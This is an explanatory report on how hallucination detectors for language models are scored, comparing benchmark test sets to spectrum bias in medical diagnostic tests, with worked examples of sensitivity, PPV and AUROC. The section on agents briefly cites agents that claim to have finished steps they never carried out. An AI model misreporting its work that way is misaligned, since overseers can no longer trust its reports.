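# Spectrum bias in hallucination detectors: from question-answering benchmarks to agents

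## What do hallucination detectors measure, and how are they scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not the content is true. Researchers call false or unsupported content hallucination. A hallucination detector is any method that scores the risk that a model's output contains hallucination, so that software can withhold the output, attach a warning or send it to a person to check.

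Developers estimate how often a detector makes mistakes by running it on outputs whose correctness they already know. Much of this testing uses short questions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), whose *OpenHalDet* benchmark covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, observe that many studies test a narrow set of tasks, typically factual question answering or mathematical reasoning. People propose using detectors much more widely, including on long reports and on software that acts on a user's behalf. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem with diagnostic tests for about half a century. A test can look accurate in a study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers, then do worse in a clinic where many patients have vague symptoms. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias, and much of what they have learned about it applies to detectors.

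### What counts as a hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. A model makes a factual error if it answers that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh. Whether an answer lacks support depends on the source it is checked against. For example, a user might supply a passage on how plastic pollution harms marine life and ocean ecosystems, then ask what harm it does. If the model answers that plastic pollution disrupts recycling in cities, the passage doesn't support that answer, even though it might be true.

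Researchers define hallucination differently. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark that includes summarization, counts a fact as hallucinated if the supplied text does not entail it, even when the fact is correct. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, separate hallucination from factual error and judge output only against the user's input and the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo, although Paris had hosted the Games that summer. Bang and colleagues call this a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If a user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where the document puts them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination by their definition, even though Paris did host the Games. OpenAI's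 *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a simpler definition, a confident answer that isn't true, under which the Tokyo answer is a hallucination and the Paris answer is not.

The same output can count as a correct detection in one study and a false alarm in another, depending on how each defines hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that any definition should state what counts as true for the task, which part of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A detector's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing those three choices.

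### How detectors produce a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The detectors that need the least computation use these probabilities, giving an output a high risk score if the model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying the probabilities makes longer outputs look riskier. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, though the model was equally sure of every token. Most methods therefore average the logarithms of the probabilities. Word choice still affects the score. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found that one model gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence about water being essential.

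Other detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) is based on the idea that repeated answers will agree where the model has learned the facts, and diverge or contradict one another where it has not. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models that outsiders can access only through a paid interface.

Semantic entropy refines the comparison by ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question. Two answers go in the same cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. The score is the entropy over clusters, −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share of the probability or, in a simpler version, its share of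 the ten answers. Ten answers with one meaning score 0. If five answers name one protein as a drug's target and five name another, the simpler version gives a score of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues aim the method at what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a new random seed can change them. Like every agreement method, it misses a common misconception that the model has learned, because the model will repeat it ten times out of ten and score 0.

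Judge models are language models that read an output, with the source text if there is one, and return a verdict. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared judges that give a probability for each of two labels, "contains the error" and "does not". The probability serves as the score, but it is not very trustworthy. The generative judge in their comparison, gpt-6-sol, gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

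### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input instead of its text. As Preiß explains in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from neighboring tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. A correctness probe uses a hidden state to predict whether the output is right. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

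The researcher starts with a set of outputs labelled right or wrong, runs each one through the model, saves the hidden states, and chooses which token and layer to use. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes the final token of the answer as the most common choice, because by then the model has processed everything before it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses the tokens in and around the exact answer, which a separate program must first locate inside a longer reply. For computer code, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses the last token of a prompt that asks the model to judge a program. Each choice assumes that the model's assessment of a claim is represented at a particular place in the text. A short answer has such a place, but in a ten-page report the researcher would have hundreds of candidates to choose from.

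The usual classifier is logistic regression. With h for the hidden state, it computes

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the labelled wrong outputs get risks near 1 and the correct ones get risks near 0, as far as the data allow. Because there may be thousands of weights and only a few hundred labelled answers, the fit can latch on to accidents of the training set, so accuracy has to come from outputs that played no part in training. The last step is to set a threshold, the risk above which the system flags an output.

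Azaria and Mitchell introduced an early example, SAPLMA, in 2023. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentences with values from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with the value from another row makes it false. They ran each statement through the language model and recorded activations at the final word from five candidate layers. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a logistic regression, but the method was otherwise the standard one. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from just learning the subject matter.

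The 20th of OPT-6.7b's 32 layers gave the best average accuracy for that model, 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The middle layer of LLAMA2-7b averaged 83%, ranging from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training data contained more information about cities, which is plausible but untested.

Azaria and Mitchell then tested the OPT version of their detector on 245 sentences that OPT had written, which three human judges checked by web search. Accuracy at the 20th layer fell to 60%, and the 28th layer was now the best, at 64%. They point out that these sentences were more open-ended than the template ones, and some had no clear truth value. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

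Li and colleagues refitted SAPLMA separately on each of their datasets and found it among the strongest of the 16 methods. It also beat semantic entropy by a wide margin on question answering, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy outperformed a logistic probe. The experiments used different models, datasets and numbers of repeated answers (five versus ten), so neither ranking can safely be attributed to the methods alone.

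### The accuracy measures

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 answers and a reliable check shows that 200 of them are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all answers that are wrong (200 out of 1,000, or 20%). Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags (160 out of 200, or 80%). Specificity is the share of correct answers that it does not flag (720 out of 800, or 90%). The remaining 10% of correct answers are false alarms, so the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (160 out of 240, or 67%).

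Someone who sees a warning cares mostly about PPV, and it depends on the other three quantities. Write p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Out of N answers, N × p are wrong and the detector flags N × p × Se of them. Another N × (1 − p) are correct, and it flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) of those. Dividing the wrong flagged answers by all flagged answers cancels N:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

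Now hold sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% and let only the prevalence change. (In practice both also shift with the kind of cases tested.)

| Prevalence | Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 | Correct answers flagged, per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In every row, the detector catches four fifths of errors and wrongly flags a tenth of correct answers. When errors are rare, the false alarms outnumber the errors it catches because there are so many more correct answers. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer reads about twelve false alarms for each real error. A detector tested on a half-false dataset such as SAPLMA's can therefore produce many more false alarms per real error on a model that is usually right, even if nothing else changes.

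Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, since lowering it catches more wrong answers but also flags more correct ones. To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one.

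AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, so it doesn't show whether a particular threshold is sensible. For example, suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four correct ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three errors and raises one false alarm. Halving every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the same threshold then flags nothing, and sensitivity drops to zero.

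SAPLMA's default threshold of 0.5 was too low for sentences the model generated itself. On these sentences, the classifier for the 28th layer had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy at the default threshold was 64%. It rated about 70% of the sentences true when only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell needed new labels from this setting to recalibrate it. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a threshold near 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

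Other summary figures, such as balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), can also hide how a detector's errors divide between missed hallucinations and false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that the judges pplx and gpt-6-sol tied at about 82.7% balanced accuracy on responses that should have stuck to a supplied source. Yet pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and raised false alarms on 3.2% of clean responses, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. At a prevalence of 5%, those rates would give a PPV of 53% for pplx and 15% for gpt-6-sol. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a wasted review.

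### From closed questions to agents

All of these measures need labels, which largely explains the popularity of closed question answering (closed QA), which uses short questions with one checkable answer. Trivia datasets come with reference answers, so a program can easily mark thousands of responses, though with some errors. A short answer also makes a single claim, so it can be marked right or wrong as a whole. When Farquhar and colleagues moved from questions to biographies, they had to break texts about 21 people into 150 claims, label each by hand, and have a model write questions that each claim might answer before they could compute semantic entropy.

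Agents differ even more from closed QA. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, and acts over several steps. Its trajectory is the full record of its steps, tool calls and observations on one task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) contrasts ordinary text generation, which has a fixed input and output, with agents, whose actions can misrepresent their plans, memory or feedback from their surroundings.

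Agents also make new kinds of errors. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, distinguishes making a bad tool call, such as searching for case law with a tool meant for statutes, from misreading a good result, such as mistaking a 2018 case for a 2008 one. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that claim to have finished a stage they never carried out. Some of these errors can't be detected from the step where they occur alone. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes an agent that cites an earlier result that doesn't exist, an error that only someone with the whole history can detect.

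Benchmarks disagree on which of these count as hallucinations. *AgentHallu* (2026) includes failing to call a necessary tool, although an omission asserts nothing false. MIRAGE-Bench applies the term only to actions that stem from fabricated or misperceived information, and treats other bad actions as ordinary errors. Researchers also have to choose between scoring steps and scoring whole trajectories, which can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of flagging each correct step, a flawless 20-step trajectory has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

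Clinical researchers have standard names for the things a study of a test must pin down, and each has a counterpart here.

| Clinical term | In medicine | For a hallucination detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The person who takes the test | One output with its prompt: an answer, a claim, an agent's step or a trajectory |
| Index test | The test under study, with its cut-off | The detector, with its threshold |
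| Target condition | The disease the test should find | A stated kind of error, such as a claim the source does not support |
| Reference standard | The procedure that establishes who has the disease, such as a biopsy | The procedure that decides which outputs are wrong, such as human review or a judge model |
| Setting | The clinic and the route by which patients reach it | The language model, task, tools and users that produce the outputs |

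## What is spectrum bias?

Spectrum bias is the error that arises when researchers try a test on one mix of people and doctors use it on another, so that the published accuracy can mislead. Sensitivity describes only people who have the disease and specificity only people who don't, so a change in how common the disease is should not change either. But both differ from clinic to clinic because the mix of people within each group differs. Some sick people are much sicker than others, and some healthy people have symptoms or habits that make them resemble the sick.

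### The carcinoembryonic antigen test

Many diagnostic tests have been introduced with optimism and later proved worthless. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to find out why, and identified two faults. Some researchers had chosen too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. Others had not kept the reading of the test independent of the final diagnosis. The phrase "spectrum bias" grew out of Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion of the patient spectrum, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, although the 1978 paper did not use it.

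One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel tumors release. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett (1994) recount the test's history in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. In an early study, 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised CEA, a sensitivity of 97%. Healthy people and patients with various other conditions had much lower levels. The test seemed useful for diagnosing bowel cancer, and perhaps even for screening. Later studies included people with less advanced bowel cancer, and people with other cancers and digestive disorders that a doctor might mistake for it. The test was much less accurate in these studies, and doctors gave up on it for diagnosis and screening but kept using it to monitor patients already diagnosed with bowel cancer.

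In *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975) tested blood that 956 elderly people in Western Australia had given in 1969, then checked four years of health records. Of the 44 people with positive tests, 6 died of cancers associated with CEA. Of the 912 with negative tests, 18 developed such cancers. The test therefore flagged 6 of 24 cancers, or 25%. This figure is rough, because some of the tumors probably began after 1969 and not all of them were in the bowel, but it is far below 97%. The 44 positives also included 15 heavy smokers, two people with pouches in the colon wall and one with a peptic ulcer. A study that compares cancer patients with healthy volunteers would include few such people.

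Research on the same antigen still has this weakness. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer*, a review of CEA in stool, rated every study at high risk of bias in patient selection because each had compared controls with people who were already diagnosed. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer* warns that some studies used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease, which may have introduced spectrum bias.

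### Why sensitivity and specificity change

Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that many diseases are a matter of degree. The usual cut-off for diabetes is a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, but a person at 6.9 is hardly different from a person at 7.1. Measurements also contain error, and a reading that is off by 0.3 can misclassify someone whose true level is 7.1 but not someone whose true level is 12. Mistakes therefore cluster near the cut-off, and a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on how many of the people tested are close to it.

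Other conditions can also push a person's result over the cut-off when they don't have the disease being tested for. Doctors use a hormone called B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure and high pressure in the lungs' arteries can raise it too. The number of false positives depends on how many patients a clinic sees who have these conditions but not heart failure.

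To show how much this matters, Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated people with a true value X, such as their real glucose level, and a reading Z that differs from X by some error. People have the disease if X is 7 or more. In the first simulation, X followed a bell curve, which they shifted up or down while keeping the cut-off at 7. When the curve is low, the few people above 7 are mostly only just above it, so the test misses many of them. Most healthy people are far below 7, so false positives are rare. As the curve moved up and prevalence rose from about 2% to about 50%, sensitivity increased and specificity decreased. Each varied by about 30%, although the test stayed the same.

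In the second simulation, X had two humps, one for healthy people and one for sick people, with few people in between. A study can get such a sample by taking its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of evaluating a pregnancy test in an antenatal clinic. Almost everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who is probably not, so the test would look better than it would in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

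In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) explain that testing the "sickest of the sick" exaggerates sensitivity and testing the "wellest of the well" exaggerates specificity. They illustrate the second effect with a study that used BNP levels to diagnose acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 (9%) had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP averaged 346 pg/mL, compared with 110 for the rest. Specificity was 76% with these patients included, and leaving them out would have raised it to about 82%.

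A sample can also make a test look worse than it is. Newman and Kohn (2020) point out in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* that a study with mostly mild cases will understate sensitivity, and a study whose healthy participants closely resemble the sick will understate specificity.

### Separating prevalence from spectrum

Positive predictive value (PPV) is lower when a disease is rarer, and a change of spectrum can lower it further. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate both effects with a hypothetical family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats.

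The doctor finds two reports. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The second tested people from the general population, 10% of whom were infected, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
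|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the hospital study | 40% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Hospital accuracy, family doctor's prevalence | 10% | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| General-population accuracy, family doctor's prevalence | 10% | 72% | 92% | 50% |

If 100 of the family doctor's 1,000 patients have an infection, the test would flag 97 of them and 27 of the other 900 based on the hospital figures, a PPV of 78%. Based on the general-population figures, it would flag 72 infected patients and 72 uninfected ones. A doctor who used the hospital figures and corrected for prevalence would still expect about four in five positive results to be right, when only half are.

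The split of the fall into 18 points from prevalence and 28 from spectrum depends on which one changes first. Using odds avoids this problem, because the odds that a positive result is right equal the odds of disease before the test multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Moving from the hospital study to the family doctor cuts the prior odds from 40:60 to 10:90, a factor of 6. The likelihood ratio drops from 97/3, or about 32, to 72/8, or 9, a factor of 3.6. Prevalence has the larger effect in this example, but it is also the part that a doctor can correct for with arithmetic.

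These numbers are illustrative and probably overstate the second effect. In the first simulation, specificity was 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rose as prevalence fell, so 92% is too low for a prevalence of 10%. With a specificity of 95%, the final PPV would be 62%.

### How large is the effect in real studies?

Researchers often compare studies of the same test using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, these odds are 80:20 and 10:90, so the ratio is 36. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) used this ratio to compare study designs across 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses.

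Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls gave odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies that tested a single group of patients. At 90% specificity, an overestimate of that size would raise the odds ratio of a test with 80% sensitivity from 36 to about 176, making its sensitivity appear to be 95%. But only five studies used this design, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, which includes 1, or no effect. The five studies covered two tests, and the overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

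Other case-control studies, which recruit people with and without the disease separately, showed little sign of inflation on average (ratio 1.1, interval 0.4 to 3.4). This suggests that separate recruitment inflates results most when it produces extreme groups, but the interval is too wide to be sure. The evidence is firmer for studies that did not enroll every eligible patient in turn. Their odds ratios were 1.5 times as high as those of studies that did (interval 1.0 to 2.1). Rutjes and colleagues suggest that researchers who pick their patients may leave out the complicated ones.

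In an earlier analysis of 184 studies, *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) also concluded that unrepresentative patients were among the main causes of overestimated accuracy. They also found that studies that did not describe their population had odds ratios 1.4 times as high as those that did.

Comparisons within a single test can be more dramatic. Kohn and colleagues describe three studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two of them, with 146 patients in total, examined whoever was convenient and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The third took 183 consecutive patients and required a yes or no even when the scan was ambiguous. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies left out ambiguous scans, which would explain the gap. *Diagnostic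 Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy appeared 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms. (A factor that large makes sense only for something like an odds ratio.)

However, a difference between settings may not come entirely from the patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analyzed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women whose true diagnosis was established by a closer examination. Among women attending routine screening, the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women referred after an abnormal smear, the figures were 93% and 60%. Pathologists then reread the slides without knowing where they came from and settled disagreements by consensus. The gap in specificity shrank from 34 points to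 15, so more than half of it may have come from what the first readers knew about the women or how carefully they read the slides.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and accuracy. Overall, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence, so two clinics whose prevalence differs by 30 points might differ in specificity by 3 to 15 points. Clinics with more disease also tend to see different kinds of patients, so prevalence probably isn't the direct cause.

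### A detector with blatant and subtle errors

Researchers who study hallucination detectors do not seem to use the term spectrum bias, so this report uses it by analogy, with wrong outputs in place of sick patients and correct outputs in place of healthy ones. Some wrong outputs score far above the detector's threshold, and others score close to correct outputs.

In a hypothetical example, a detector's scores for correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for errors have the same standard deviation but higher means. Blatant errors, such as an invented court case, average 2.5, and subtle errors, such as a real case with the wrong year, average 0.8. The detector flags answers that score above 1.28, which includes 10% of correct answers.

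The threshold is 1.22 below the average blatant error, so the detector catches 88.9% of them. It is 0.48 above the average subtle error, so the detector catches 31.6% of those. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the two. If 80% of the errors in a test set are blatant, it is

0.8 × 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.316 = 0.77

and if only 20% are blatant, it is

0.2 × 0.889 + 0.8 × 0.316 = 0.43.

AUROC also depends on the spectrum, although people often treat it as safer to compare across settings because it doesn't depend on prevalence or a threshold. A random blatant error scores higher than a random correct answer 96% of the time, and a random subtle error does so 71% of the time, so the first mix gives an AUROC of 0.91 and the second gives 0.76.

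Correct answers can also become harder to classify. A detector might give an unusual but true claim a higher risk score than a familiar one. If the average score of correct answers rises from 0 to 0.5, the same threshold flags 22% of them instead of 10%. The table shows both changes, with prevalence fixed at 20%.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of errors blatant, easy correct answers | 77% | 10% | 0.91 | 66% |
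| 20% of errors blatant, easy correct answers | 43% | 10% | 0.76 | 52% |
| 20% of errors blatant, harder correct answers | 43% | 22% | 0.65 | 33% |

Every row has the same detector and the same share of wrong answers. Yet the share of errors the detector catches falls from three quarters to less than half, and the share of its flags that are correct falls from two thirds to one third. Changing the threshold would help only in part. Raising it to 1.78 would bring false positives back down to 10%, but sensitivity would drop to 28%.

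These changes are large but not extreme by medical standards. The shift from mostly blatant to mostly subtle errors divides the diagnostic odds ratio by about 4.5, close to the very uncertain factor of 4.9 that Rutjes and colleagues found for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Both changes together divide it by about 11. Measurements are needed to tell whether real detectors face shifts this large, which depends partly on how benchmarks choose their cases.

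An error is "blatant" or "subtle" only relative to a particular detector. Semantic entropy misses a misconception that a model repeats every time, but a judge model with access to a reliable source might catch it easily. A benchmark with few such misconceptions would therefore favor semantic entropy over the judge. Newman and Kohn make a similar point about a contest in which computer programs and pathologists looked for cancer on 129 slides. The best program had an AUROC of 0.994, and 11 pathologists working at a realistic speed averaged 0.810. An unusual set of slides could explain that result only if it was unusually hard for people and also easy for programs. This seems unlikely, since a pathologist who spent 30 hours on the slides reached 0.966.

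Subtle errors can also be serious. In medicine, severe disease is often easier to detect than mild disease, but hallucinations have no such regular link between harm and ease of detection. A sentence that gives a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten can be as fluent and confident as one that gives the correct dose. A detector with a sensitivity of 77% could miss mostly trivial errors or mostly serious ones, so a developer has to examine the missed errors to find out which.

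### Bias or effect?

Some researchers object to the word "bias". Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead and recommended that researchers report accuracy separately for different groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer "effect", because they consider variation between groups inherent in how tests work. An estimate from a narrow group can be valid for that group. For example, CEA was high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer, and the mistake was to expect the same in people with early cancer.

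Elie and Coste call it a spectrum effect whenever sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and a spectrum bias only when the likelihood ratios differ as well. A doctor uses likelihood ratios to work out how probable disease is after a test, so a difference there could change a decision. In Elie and Coste's smear data, when pathologists read the slides routinely, age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no significant independent effect on the likelihood ratios, so they count it as an effect without bias. When the slides were reread blind, age did change the likelihood ratios, so they count it as a source of bias.

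The distinction is not clear-cut, because the two likelihood ratios of any informative test, one for positive results and one for negative results, together determine its sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one of the ratios must change too. Elie and Coste can show only that a difference is too small to detect, or that it affects only one kind of result. In the unadjusted figures from the routine readings, the positive likelihood ratio was 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for older women, which is not a negligible difference.

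A simpler usage keeps "effect" for the variation itself and "bias" for the error of applying a figure to a mix of cases it does not fit. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, notes that studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, which may be inaccurate for a particular patient's subgroup. The detector's 77% sensitivity is such an average. It is correct for a test set in which 80% of errors are blatant, but biased when a developer quotes it for a product in which most errors are subtle.

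### Spectrum bias and distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the data a system receives in use differ from the data used to build or test it. A change of spectrum is one kind of distribution shift, so it is fair to ask why anyone needs a medical term for it.

The medical account's main advantage is that it predicts which metric will be wrong and in which direction, whereas "distribution shift" covers any change in the inputs. An epidemiologist would ask separately what happened to the wrong outputs, to the correct outputs and to the balance between them. Subtler errors lower sensitivity but don't affect specificity. Correct outputs that look more like errors lower specificity. If errors only become rarer, PPV falls while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A developer could read a hundred outputs from a new setting and form a rough view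 on each of these changes before collecting enough labels to measure accuracy there.

The medical term also emphasizes the test set, while discussions of distribution shift often concern a classifier trained on one dataset and used on another. A judge model may need no training on hallucinations, but its measured accuracy still depends on which errors the benchmark contains. Even a probe whose training and test data match perfectly will look too good if both consist of clear-cut cases.

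A probe can also go wrong in a new setting because its scores for the same type of error change, which is a separate problem from spectrum bias. In the worked example, only the mix of errors changed, and the scores for each type stayed the same. But a probe might give the same kind of mistake a score of 2.5 in a trivia answer and 0.3 in a legal memo, because the language model represents the two texts differently. Blood tests are less prone to this, since a given concentration of CEA should produce much the same reading in any competent laboratory. When only the mix has changed, a developer can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting the results for each type of case. If the scores have changed, reweighting will give the wrong answer, and the developer needs labelled outputs from the new setting.

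## How do benchmarks select cases that are easier to classify?

A detector's score depends on which errors the benchmark contains. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort hallucination benchmarks by where the errors come from. A model makes natural errors while doing an ordinary task, and people label them afterwards. A person or a language model writes synthetic errors on purpose. Some designers provoke a model into real errors, for example by asking it about a document they have withheld. Each method produces its own mix of blatant and subtle errors, which may not resemble the mix that occurs in a product.

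### Errors written to order

Natural errors can be too rare to collect easily. *HalOmi* (2023), a machine translation benchmark, gives this as the reason earlier researchers induced errors artificially, and warns that conclusions drawn from induced errors are unlikely to hold for natural ones.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of written errors for question answering. ChatGPT was given a question, a supporting passage and the right answer, and told to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. It wrote two for each question and then picked the more plausible. In one example from the instructions, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70. *HalluMix* (2025) replaces the correct answer with another plausible answer. In *Lynx* (2024), Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues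 had GPT-4o make small changes to correct answers so that they no longer matched the source. Their benchmark, HaluBench, combines these altered answers with items from older datasets.

These designers wanted difficult cases, and to some extent they got them. ChatGPT classified only 63% of HaluEval's question-answering items correctly. But an error that is plausible to a reader may still be easy for a probe to detect. If a model has learned that the road is off Highway 60, its activations may well react to the number 70. In use, that model would have answered 60 and not made this error. Its own mistakes are more likely to be on questions where it has not learned a fact that contradicts them.

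CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) compared natural and synthetic errors directly in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They trained probes on Llama-2-13b's activations for news summaries, conversations and restaurant descriptions. The natural errors were the model's own. People or ChatGPT made the synthetic ones by editing summaries or source facts so that the two no longer agreed. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV.

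| Trained on → tested on | Summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural → natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Written → written | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Written → natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural → written | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Random flagging, natural errors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

A developer who trained and tested the restaurant probe on written errors would see an F1 of 0.99, but the same probe scores 0.71 on natural errors, no better than random flagging. The higher scores on written errors alone don't prove that those errors were easier, because F1 also depends on prevalence. Half of the synthetic responses contained errors, compared with 28% of natural summaries, 70% of conversations and 54% of restaurant descriptions. But prevalence can't explain the drop from 0.90 to 0.71, because both scores come from the same set of natural restaurant descriptions.

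Training on deliberately inserted errors sometimes works much better. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine hallucinations, though with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as about 83%. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 252 false alarms, which gives a PPV of 7%.

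### Paired answers and forced balance

Many benchmarks pair a right answer with a wrong one for each question. *KnowHalu* (2024), for example, tests on such pairs from HaluEval. This resembles a matched case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with a disease and match each one with a healthy person of the same age and sex. Matching makes the comparison fair in one respect, because a detector can't score well just because the wrong answers are about harder subjects.

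However, pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to each question also removes a useful signal, the question's difficulty. A model makes more mistakes on hard questions, so a detector that recognizes them can help in practice. Suppose a detector samples ten answers to a question and uses their semantic entropy as the risk score for each answer the benchmark supplies. Both answers in a pair get the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if the method would predict the model's own errors well.

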